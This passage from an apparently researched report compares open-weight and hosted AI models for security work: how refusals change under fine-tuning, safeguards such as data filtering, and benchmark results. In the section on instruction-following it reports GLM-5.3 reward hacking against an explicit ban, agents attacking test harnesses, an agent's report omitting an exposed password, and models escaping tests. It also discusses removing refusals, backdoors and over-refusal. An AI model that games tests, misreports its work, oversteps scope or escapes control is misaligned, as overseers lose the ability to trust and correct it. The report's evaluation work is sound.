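| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (text and images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Openly harmful training data raised the rate far more, to about 80% for Llama and 92% for GPT-3.5. With harmless data, malware was among the subjects where safety fell most consistently. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models forget some of their earlier safety training, or that training for helpfulness works against it. Adding refusal examples to the harmless data lowered the rate, but GPT-3.5's was still about 20% after training on Alpaca.

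Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, got more mixed results. They fine-tuned four small open-weight models on five harmless datasets, including school maths and science questions, and tested them with 1,840 harmful prompts. On average, only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, gave more harmful answers after fine-tuning than before. The two models with 8 billion parameters gave about as many as before. Qwen-3-4B, which had given many harmful answers at first, gave fewer.

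The results may disagree partly because safety was measured at different points in training. In the newer tests, safety generally fell early in training and then recovered. Qi and colleagues took their main results after a single pass through the data, which may be near the low point. A company would probably keep the version that does its task best, which in the newer tests was usually the last one. The newer tests also used newer models, which may explain some of the disagreement.

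Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that some of the apparent harm was a scoring error. Two of the datasets taught models to answer with a single letter or word, and some models then answered harmful requests the same way. These models had lost the ability to answer properly, but Llama Guard, the AI model that judged the answers, marked many of their replies as unsafe, even though a single letter would not help anyone carry out a harmful request.

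Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse too much. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, this happened to a small Qwen model early in its refusal training. A team that tries to restore lost refusals may therefore end up with a model that blocks more of the team's own work.

### Why refusals change so easily

Research has traced refusal in many models to a simple internal feature, as David and Gervais note in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026). This suggests that refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge of subjects such as malware in place and mainly changes whether the model will use it. A small change to the weights can then affect refusals on many subjects at once, and training on unrelated data may cause such a change by accident. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly proposes that harmless fine-tuning can disrupt an internal mechanism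 that steers harmful requests towards a refusal.

If the mechanism is simple, it should also be easy to repair. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, transferred the original model's refusal feature into the fine-tuned one. They report substantially better refusal of harmful requests and almost no change in false refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) instead describes how to protect the relevant structure during fine-tuning. Such methods help a team that wants to keep its model's refusals, but they can't stop someone who wants to remove them, because that person can choose not to use the methods.

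Deliberate retraining can change what a model refuses much more than fine-tuning that weakens refusals by accident, as it did when OpenAI turned GPT-5.6 Sol into the far more permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber. Anyone with enough skill and hardware can retrain an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, so its refusals as released don't limit what a modified copy will do.

### Training on security data

In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) assembled 54,928 pairs of instructions and responses on security subjects such as malware and phishing, and fine-tuned seven open-weight models on them. They then attacked the models with prompts based on OWASP's list of ten risks for language models. Scores range from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure).

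The table gives the scores for prompt injection, in which an attacker's input makes the model misbehave, and each model's accuracy on CyberMetric, a 10,000-question test of security knowledge.

| Model | Prompt injection score, before → after | CyberMetric accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 Mini 3.8B | 0.88 → 0.40 | 4.8% → 19.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.90 → 0.25 | 74.8% → 88.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.87 → 0.30 | 54.1% → 66.1% |
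| Llama 3 8B | 0.92 → 0.35 | 36.0% → 50.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 → 0.15 | 71.3% → 88.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 → 0.25 | 43.3% → 59.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.85 → 0.20 | 66.1% → 74.8% |

Safety scores fell for every model in all ten categories. But the dataset deliberately includes malicious material, so the study doesn't show that fine-tuning on a company's own logs or vulnerability reports would lower scores as much. ElZemity and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the malicious examples from that of the benign ones.

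The scores also don't measure refusals directly. They cover attempts to extract private data or produce misinformation, for example, and many of the prompts disguised the request or used several turns of conversation. So Llama 3.1's fall from 0.95 to 0.15 doesn't mean that it went from refusing 95% of harmful requests to refusing 15%. The study has no matching set of legitimate requests either, so it can't show whether fine-tuning made the models more useful to defenders.

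The gains in knowledge may be smaller than they look. CyberMetric is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so guessing should score about 25%. Phi 3 Mini scored 4.8% before fine-tuning, which suggests it often failed to answer in a form the scoring program could read. Some of its improvement may just be better formatting.

Another team's figures support this suspicion. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) report that the standard chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B scored 85.9% on the 500-question version of CyberMetric. On the same number of questions, ElZemity and colleagues measured 58.0% before fine-tuning and 64.6% after. If both teams started from the same version of Qwen, ElZemity's fine-tuned model did worse than Weerawardhena's untouched one. ElZemity's fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.8%, only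 about 3 points above Weerawardhena's figure for the original.

### Cisco's Foundation-Sec models

Cisco took a different route. It started from the "base" version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse, and trained it further on security text. According to *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025), the resulting model matched the much larger Llama 3.1 70B on some security tasks. Cisco then turned it into a chat model (Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct) and a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

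Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, tested both with 400 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark.

| Model and set-up | Refused or handled safely |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (Meta's chat model) | 62.75% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, default system prompt | 95.00% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, no system prompt | 54.25% |
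| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, with system prompt | 93.00% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, with system prompt and Llama Guard | 98.25% |

These results show that a model specialised in security can refuse some requests. They don't show that security training strengthened existing refusals, because the base model had no refusal training. Cisco says neither model had dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction tuning, although the reasoning model's training data included some safety examples.

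With the same weights, the system prompt raised the reasoning model's result by 38.75 points, more than the gap between Meta's chat model and Cisco's. Yang and colleagues mention no system prompt for Llama, so different instructions may account for much of that gap. A team that self-hosts either Cisco model can rewrite the prompt to suit its work, but anyone else who hosts the model can rewrite it too.

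Neither Cisco report counts how many legitimate requests the models refused, so models with high scores may also have refused some of those. HarmBench covers malware along with subjects such as hate speech and self-harm, so the rate for malware could be much lower than the overall rate of 93%.

Cisco's training improved some security skills much more than others. On a test of identifying the type of weakness behind a published vulnerability, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 53.1%, Cisco's chat model 70.4% and its reasoning model 75.3%. On SecBench, a broader test of security knowledge, the three scored 74.9%, 74.4% and 72.5%. Such a model might greatly help a team that sorts vulnerability reports but offer no gain as a general security assistant.

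### A willing model may still lack the skill

A model completes a task only if it is both willing and able. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how much a determined attacker could change the model's willingness and ability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, in which researchers acted as an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They trained one version of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, and others to be as skilled as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI didn't release any of these versions.

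The first kind of training reduced refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. Its test results improved only if refusals had been lowering them.

On one biology test about the stages of creating a biological threat, the original model scored zero because it refused every question. After training, it scored above 20%, OpenAI's baseline for human experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the model's use of a web browser, so the model evidently had much of the ability before training.

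In the cybersecurity tests, the original model never refused, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Further training on hacking challenges raised its score on professional-level ones only slightly, within the margin of error. No version beat o3, a hosted OpenAI model of the time. In the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, struggling with tools, or giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

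According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of cyber capability. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in a reassuring answer. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data was limited and their harness simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have gotten better results from the model. Open-weight models have improved greatly since 2025, so the low scores are weak evidence of what a modified GLM-5.3 could do. The study still shows that removing refusals and adding skill are separate changes, and that one can succeed without the other.

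David and Gervais give another reason to distinguish between the two. For each of four open-weight models, they compared the standard version with one that a third party had modified to refuse less. Every version attempted the same 30 authorised security tasks, five times each, in a sealed-off environment.

| Model | Standard version: successes in 150 runs | Less restricted version: successes in 150 runs |
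|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 | 21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 8 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0 |

Whoever modified the less restricted Gemma versions probably changed more than their refusals, so the versions' better results don't show that refusals had been suppressing the models' skill. The standard Gemma 4 31B never refused any of the tasks. It often read the right file and then failed to name the faulty code. The less restricted versions were also much better at ordinary programming, where refusals shouldn't matter.

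The modified Llama model failed 124 of its 150 runs because of trouble with the tools, compared with 35 for the standard version. A team that downloads a "less restricted" model therefore can't assume that only the refusals have changed. Every Gemma version, modified or not, failed all the tasks that required it to demonstrate a flaw or check that a patch worked.

### Safeguards meant to last

If removing a model's refusals exposes dangerous information it learned in training, a developer could try to keep that information out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering out text related to biological threats. The resulting models lacked that knowledge and resisted later attempts to train it back in. However, filtering doesn't seem to stop models from attempting to comply with harmful requests, even though they may lack the information to do so.

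Weaker filtering may achieve little. OpenAI removed some hazardous biology text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini, an OpenAI model built without that reduction, to stop refusing, and then compared the two. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the reduction had no clear effect.

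Security knowledge is probably harder to filter than knowledge of biological threats. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small part of the training data. Instructions for growing a dangerous virus fit that description, but much of what an attacker needs to know about software also appears in programming manuals, bug reports and patches. For example, programmers have to know how an oversized input can overwrite a program's memory to prevent it from happening. Filtering out every such explanation would also make the model worse at writing and repairing code. If the filter removed only finished exploits, it would harm ordinary programming less, but a capable model might work out the missing steps from its general knowledge.

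*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also warns that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information. It suggests that a developer could give the public a filtered model and trusted users a full one. The developer could add the missing material later at reasonable cost, but an adversary would find this expensive. Another technique confines the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that this also yields two versions, one of which the developer could reserve for trusted users. For security work, either approach would resemble vetted access, except that the public model would be less able to help as well as less willing.

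It's unclear how well such methods would work on the largest models. The protein study cites encouraging tests in which filtering reduced the unwanted skill more in larger models, but the largest model tested had only 1.8 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of GLM-5.2's.

Tamper-resistant training leaves the knowledge in place and tries to make the model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. Qi and colleagues noted in 2023 that researchers had proposed this for smaller models, and in 2025 Wallace and colleagues still listed it among the approaches that need more development. Like filtering, it could also hinder defenders, who may want to fine-tune a model on the kind of security task that the developer is trying to block.

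### A fair before-and-after test

A team that fine-tunes a model should test its refusals before and after, and change nothing else between the two tests. The prompts, judge, system prompt, harness and sampling settings (which control how much chance affects the model's choice of words) should all stay the same. For example, someone who tested Cisco's reasoning model without a system prompt before an update and with one afterwards could wrongly credit the update with a gain of almost 39 points.

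The test needs both legitimate and harmful requests, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful ones. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own safety measures. The legitimate requests should come from the team's real work, and some should look suspicious, because a model is most likely to refuse those by mistake.

In this invented example of how to read the results, a team sends its model 100 legitimate and 100 harmful requests before fine-tuning, then repeats the test on four fine-tuned versions.

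| Version | Legitimate requests refused | Harmful requests carried out | Likely change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 10 | |
| A | 5 | 10 | Better at telling the two kinds apart |
| B | 5 | 40 | More willing to answer everything |
| C | 100 | 0 | Refuses everything |
| D | 0 | 0 | Answers every request with a single letter |

Versions A and B help defenders equally often and differ only on the harmful requests. Version D has a perfect score on both error rates but is useless, so the team also has to check whether the answers are correct and complete, preferably on some ordinary programming tasks as well as security ones. If a model's results change as much on programming tasks as on security tasks, as happened with Gemma, a change in refusals probably isn't the main cause.

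Small differences may be due to chance. Suppose that after fine-tuning, the model carries out six harmful requests it had refused and refuses two it had carried out. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time. Testing more prompts, with several attempts at each, would give a firmer answer. The team should also read a sample of the responses itself, since an automatic judge can make the same mistake hundreds of times.

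## What does a team gain and lose by switching to an open-weight model?

A team that runs an open-weight model itself keeps its data in-house and can use the same version for as long as it likes, but it usually gives up some capability. In mid-2026, the leading open-weight models performed about as well as hosted models four to seven months older, and they were less reliable on long tasks. They often cost less per task, but the largest need hardware that most security teams don't have.

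### Four to seven months behind

In July 2026 AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier hosted models, partly on 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally need an expert with at least ten years in security. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

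GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) puts its lag behind Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months. CAISI (2026) also rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability as similar to Opus 4.6's. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other part used simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. "The Last Ones" is a corporate network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack path, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Opus 4.5 got about as far, so the lag on this test was nearly seven months. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models for cyber tasks.

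AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. Irregular's tests point to the second explanation. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found the model's technical depth on short tasks comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But GLM-5.2 solved none of the multi-stage attacks in Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, where the three hosted models did better. It often completed the early stages but failed to build on them.

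How much capability a team loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on which hosted models were released during the lag, not just on how long the lag is. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out between Opus 4.6 in February and GLM-5.2 in June, and they brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had measured. A team with access to those two models could have lost far more by choosing GLM-5.2 in June than a four-month lag suggests.

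### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI had planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3. It instead tested K3 jointly with CAISI, and the two institutes ran only a selection of the tests because of how the model was hosted. The results, which NIST published in July and updated in August, therefore include no score on the 70 tasks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones", average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
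| ExploitBench, tasks where the exploit could run any code | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | not given in figures |

ExploitBench's overall score gives credit for partial progress. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the benchmark grades 16 separate capabilities, which is how K3 could score 32% without finishing one full exploit.

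K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable hosted models did so in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, so K3 is probably less reliable than they are, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The network had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

Open-weight models have improved quickly. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model could solve any scenario in CyScenarioBench. K3 was the first open-weight model to do so, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, and GLM-5.3 then completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. AsiaOne compares this with nine of ten for GPT-6 Astra, though the two tests weren't identical. Completing a scenario "at least once" is also a lenient standard for a team that doesn't have time for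 repeated attempts.

### What a task costs

AISI's figures show that the open-weight models cost far less. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, so the figures apply to a team that buys access from Z.ai or DeepSeek, not to one that runs the models on its own machines.

| Comparison | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One task: Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| One task: Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |
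| 100 million tokens: Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | about $85 | about $46 |
| 100 million tokens: Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | about $85 | $1.19 |

V4-Pro was about 71 times cheaper per token than Opus 4.5 but only 45 times cheaper per task, which suggests it used about 60% more tokens per task. GLM-5.2 seems to have used fewer tokens than Opus 4.6. Both estimates assume the models had a similar mix of input and output tokens.

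The per-task figures cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, which are probably the easier ones. On harder tasks, failed attempts can cancel out a cheap model's price advantage. A practitioner who publishes as theartificialq ran older models against practice machines, with three tests for most of them. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 54 million tokens and $9.14 per test and scored 15 out of 100, while GPT-5.3-Codex scored 100 for $4.69.

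*Watching Agents Work* found no clear price difference between open and closed models. Its author, Koyalwar, works at ProjectDiscovery, which makes vulnerability scanners, and ran agents against 54 practice websites without showing them the source code. The cheapest approach cost about a hundredth as much as the most expensive, and both kinds of model were spread across that range. Kimi K3 attempted all 54 sites for $24.09.

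In the same study, four open-weight models solved 52 sites between them, counting every site that at least one of the four solved, and the Claude models, up to Opus 4.8, solved 48. K3, the best of the open-weight models, solved 45 by itself, which is the more relevant number for a team that can run only one model. Koyalwar doesn't claim a difference between the two groups, because changing the harness moved the results by more than that four-site gap.

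### How many flaws, and how many false alarms?

To compare models on code review, a team needs to measure both precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) and recall (the share of real flaws that the model reports). Suppose a program has 20 flaws. Model A reports 10 flaws, 8 of them real, so its precision is 80% and its recall is 40% (8 of 20). Model B reports 20 flaws, 10 of them real, so its precision and recall are both 50%. Model B finds two more real flaws than Model A, but the team has to investigate ten false alarms instead of two.

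Benchmarks often combine precision and recall into one score, and the choice of score can change which model ranks higher. A leads 0.53 to 0.50 on F1, which weights the two equally, but B leads 0.50 to 0.44 on F2, which gives recall more weight.

Two companies published such tests in July 2026. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, reported its results in *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* (2026). Its test scores models by F1 and covers one kind of flaw, the insecure direct object reference, which lets one user reach another user's records. In Vercel's *DeepsecBench*, Ubl and Dodds (2026) gave models 50 files from an undisclosed open-source project with 231 known flaws and scored the models by F2. Vercel ran the benchmark through a service it sells, which routes requests to many companies' models. The table shows the seven models in both tests, each at the setting where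 it did best in Vercel's.

| Model | Semgrep: precision | Semgrep: recall | Vercel: precision | Vercel: flaws found | Vercel: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88% | 25% | 96% | 71 | $55.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86% | 19% | 81% | 53 | $24.59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 14% | 96% | 41 | $43.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87% | 20% | 95% | 37 | $27.81 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 68% | 23% | 77% | 34 | $12.38 |
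| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 86% | 24% | 63% | 20 | $11.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 21% | 81% | 13 | $7.56 |

Sol had the highest recall in both tests but still missed most of the flaws. The open-weight models ranked differently in the two tests. Semgrep advises treating GLM-5.2 as a workable alternative to Opus and K3 as a riskier one, but K3 found 14 more flaws than GLM-5.2 in Vercel's test. The choice of score can't explain this, because GLM-5.2 beat K3 on both precision and recall in Semgrep's test and trailed it on both in Vercel's. The tests also covered different kinds of flaw and different code, and either could matter. On the largest codebase in Semgrep's set, K3's F1 score fell to about 6%, while GLM-5.2 and the hosted models averaged about 20%.

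Semgrep's scores for GLM-5.2 are also inconsistent. Its published F1 score is 0.345, but a precision of 86.3% and a recall of 23.8% would give 0.373. Averaging over several codebases might explain the difference. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports 39% from an earlier Semgrep test. Semgrep's scores for GLM-5.2, K3 and Opus 4.8 (0.345, 0.340 and 0.343) are too close to rank the three models.

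A team that mainly wants to save money may not need an open-weight model. At a lower reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Terra found 23 flaws for $5.15 with 92% precision, better than GLM-5.2 on all three measures. Giving GLM-5.2 more time to reason raised its cost to $51.84, and it found one fewer flaw than before. These costs are for only 50 files. Ubl and Dodds estimate that one pass over a full production codebase would cost about $1,200 with K3 and more than $5,000 with Sol.

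The harness can matter as much as the choice of model. Tencent (2026) reports that GLM-5.1, running in Tencent's multi-agent system, solved 84.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws. Z.ai had reported 68.7% for the same model in Claude Code. In Semgrep's harness, Sol's recall rose from 25% to 73%, with many more false alarms, while K3's rose only from 23% to 30%. A team that switches models and keeps its harness may therefore see a wider gap between the models than tests with a simple prompt suggest.

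### Models that fit on one machine

Many teams couldn't run GLM-5.2 or K3 themselves and would need a much smaller model. In *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, McGrath (2026) tested six open-weight models of 24 to 87 billion parameters for TrustedSec, a penetration testing company. The target was Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop used for security training. Each model made 100 attempts at each of eight short challenges, 4,800 runs in all.

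Overall success rates ranged from 85.4% for Qwen3 32B to 98.5% for Gemma 4 31B, and the largest model ranked fourth. Devstral Small 2, with 24 billion parameters, succeeded 95.6% of the time and took about 23 seconds per run.

These rates somewhat overstate the models' ability. All six had learned Juice Shop's weaknesses in training, and in one challenge nearly every success came by an easier route than the intended one. When McGrath tried challenges in which a model had to extract data from a database over many dependent steps, Qwen3.5 27B failed all 256 attempts, though it had succeeded in 97.5% of its runs on the short challenges. McGrath suspects the harness caused the failures, because it had no proper memory. Claude Code solved all the challenges in under ten minutes, but it had far better tools, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the model.

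A small model may therefore be good enough to check whether a particular page has a common weakness, but a team shouldn't expect it to carry out a whole test. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* similarly reports that a small Qwen 3.6 model, which can run on a laptop when quantised, regularly outperformed Opus 4.6 in some of its scenarios but is not a drop-in replacement for Opus.

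### Will the model stay within its instructions?

Irregular found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 ignored instructions. This matters most to penetration testers, who must keep an agent within an agreed scope. Pogorelec (2026) describes the tests in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model used a version of the code it had memorized during training. The instructions didn't forbid this, and Irregular has seen hosted models do it too. But it makes the results a poor guide to how well GLM-5.3 would review a company's private code, which wasn't in its training data.

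In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output remembered code. The model repeatedly did it anyway, word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means getting the result a test rewards by breaking the test's rules. Anyone who checked only the answers would have counted these runs as successes.

A ban on remembered code is an odd rule, and breaking it harms nobody. It may also be harder to follow than "test only these three servers", since a model can't simply choose what it has memorised. So although the finding shows that an explicit instruction may not be enough to restrain GLM-5.3, it doesn't show that the model would attack the wrong server. Irregular advises organisations to test whether the model follows such instructions before they give it more access. Blocking network traffic to every address except the permitted servers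 is a firmer limit than an instruction in the prompt.

Koyalwar's agents strayed for a different reason. They sometimes attacked the software running the test instead of the target website, but nobody had told them the software was off limits, and they seemed to think it was part of the challenge. In about a quarter of the runs Koyalwar checked for this, the agent got its result by an unintended route. One agent stopped using the flaw it had found because it came across an exposed password. Its final report described an ordinary success and didn't mention the password, so a client reading it wouldn't learn that the password was exposed.

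Koyalwar could work this out because open-weight models show their full reasoning, while Anthropic's models show only a summary that omits much of it. Access to the full reasoning is an advantage of switching for a team that has to account for what its agent did on a client's network.

None of this shows that hosted models follow instructions better. Irregular's published results for GLM-5.3 don't include a hosted model tested under the same ban, and OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. AsiaOne cites a Reuters count of at least 20 studies in which agents built on Chinese models deceived users, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. The same article says there was no evidence of such agents escaping their operators' control, unlike agents at US companies.

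### Privacy, versions and hardware

Self-hosting lets a team analyse stolen passwords or a client's source code without sending them to an AI company, which was one reason it suited Hugging Face. Semgrep notes that sending source code to an American cloud provider is a compliance problem in some regions. A team gets this benefit only if it runs the model on its own machines. If it uses GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, through Z.ai's service, it still sends its data to another company. A self-hosted model can also leak data if its harness is allowed to search the web.

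A provider can't change or withdraw a copy that the team has already downloaded. This helps with work that has to be repeatable, such as running the same check before every release, and it protects the team from sudden withdrawals, like that of Fable 5 in June. But a downloaded model doesn't improve on its own. GLM-5.3 came out about two months after GLM-5.2, and a team that wants to keep up has to install and test each new version.

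Memory is the main obstacle to self-hosting. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters. Even if each is compressed to half a byte, which is common, the weights take up 375 gigabytes, which requires at least five graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need at least 18 of these processors at the same compression. It uses only 104 billion parameters for any one token, which makes it faster, but all 2.8 trillion still have to be in memory. Processing long logs takes more memory. In *GLM 5.2*, the programmer okuvshynov found the model far too slow to run at home and rented access from a hosting company instead.

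Hardware costs also affect whether switching saves money. Suppose a server that can run GLM-5.2 costs $15,000 a month (an invented figure). At AISI's prices, the server would have to replace about 990 Opus 4.6 tasks a month to break even, or about 2,450 tasks bought from Z.ai. A team with a steady stream of code to scan might reach those numbers. A team that only wants a fallback model for emergencies won't, so it would spend more on keeping the server available than it saves.

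### Licences and country of origin

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2*. The licence allows commercial use and modification but offers no warranty. Other open-weight models may have different terms, so a company should review a model's licence before building a product on it.

GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek all come from Chinese companies, which raises legal and technical worries. Z.ai is on the US government's Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies it names. *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) advises companies to consider this before sending data through Z.ai's service. A team that downloads the weights avoids that problem but might still be affected by future rules. Semgrep lists several American proposals from the past year, including one that would make US companies hosting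 Chinese models liable for security breaches. A team with government clients might have to replace its model at short notice.

The technical worry is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the developer or someone else trained into the model. Semgrep found no evidence of one in its testing. That is mildly reassuring, but a backdoor triggered only by a particular phrase would be very unlikely to show up in a benchmark. The team could inspect the weights for a backdoor, but the tools for doing so are still limited. Running the model without internet access would stop it from sending data out, though it could still write subtly flawed code.

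### Weaker models or weaker safeguards?

K3's lower capability hurts a team when the model stalls on a long attack or raises false alarms. Its lack of filters and monitoring is a separate matter that published comparisons mostly leave out. In the K3 test, for instance, the institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so they measured a wider gap than a customer with standard access would notice on work that the filters block.

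A more skilled model can find fewer flaws than a weaker one if it refuses too often. In Vercel's test, Sol found 71 flaws, K3 found 34 and GLM-5.2 found 20. If flaws were spread evenly through the code, filters would have to block Sol on more than roughly 52% of it before K3 found more, and on more than roughly 72% before GLM-5.2 did. Saebo and colleagues found that Sol refused about 24% of requests to analyse code. At that rate, it would still find about 54 flaws, well ahead of both. But Sol refused every request for a proof of concept, so a much weaker model that complies is more useful for that task. Ubl and Dodds couldn't rank Fable 5 because it declined the work.

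So a team may be better off switching only for the blocked tasks. Vetted access could make even that switch unnecessary for some teams, but Koyalwar went through verification and still couldn't run the study on Mythos or Fable.

A team that switches to a self-hosted model also loses the provider's monitoring, which might catch an employee misusing the model or an agent that has started to follow instructions planted in a malicious file. The team then has to detect these problems itself. The filters that might stop a hijacked agent are largely the same ones that block an incident responder's legitimate work, but a self-hosting team can tune its own filters to the work it does.

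Fasano and colleagues stress that open-weight models make attackers more capable. This harm affects everyone, and one team can't reduce it by declining to use the model, because attackers can still download the weights.

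## How can a team choose and combine models?

A team can test several models on its own past work, assign each kind of task to the model that handles it best, and decide in advance when to use a fallback model. A combination can work better than any single model because a stronger model does the tasks it accepts and a more permissive one handles the rest. But the gain is smaller if the refused tasks are also the hardest, and switching models carelessly can hide failures or allow work that nobody authorised.

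### Listing the tasks and building a test

The list of tasks should come from what analysts do. Cyber Security News advises teams to start by recording where their analysts use AI in practice, rather than where the company has approved it. If an analyst pastes suspicious scripts into a model's chat window every day, the team depends on that model, even if it isn't in any official procedure.

For some tasks, a team can choose between models before testing them. PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face* points out that Anthropic makes access to Fable 5 conditional on logging and human review of conversations. Incident evidence can contain passwords and customer records, so many organisations can't accept those terms, however rarely the model refuses. For models that run locally, memory is the first limit. *Local LLMs for Cybersecurity* (Aleinikov, 2026) recommends choosing a model by task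 and graphics memory, then testing the quality of the evidence it produces.

For the remaining tasks, the team can build a private test from perhaps 30 past cases. Each case needs the material the analyst had, the question, and the answer the team eventually confirmed. Before sending a case to a hosted model, the team should replace real passwords and names with fake ones but leave the attack code in, because that is what sets off the filters. A batch of malware could get an account flagged, so it makes sense to warn the provider first. The test should also contain a few requests that a model ought to refuse, such as scanning a server outside the contract, because otherwise the model that refuses least will look best.

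A team should test each model in the harness and under the restrictions it will have in daily use. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 89 command-line tasks, first with full access and then with limits typical of a large company: no administrator rights, a mostly read-only file system and a short list of permitted websites. Every model solved fewer tasks and cost more under the limits, but the size of the change varied widely. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 18.3 percentage points and cost 21% more, while Grok 4.5 lost 7.1 points but cost 167% more. Changing the harness could lower a model's score even further. With full access, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 71.9% of the tasks in Codex but 34.5% in Grok Build.

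### What to record

For every attempt, the team should record refusals separately from wrong answers, and note how much money and analysts' time the attempt took. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes a test of diagnosing rare diseases on which Fable 5 scored 0.36% and three other models scored between 20.9% and 27.7%. But Fable 5 refused nearly every case, so its score came from six answers and is almost useless for judging its skill at diagnosis.

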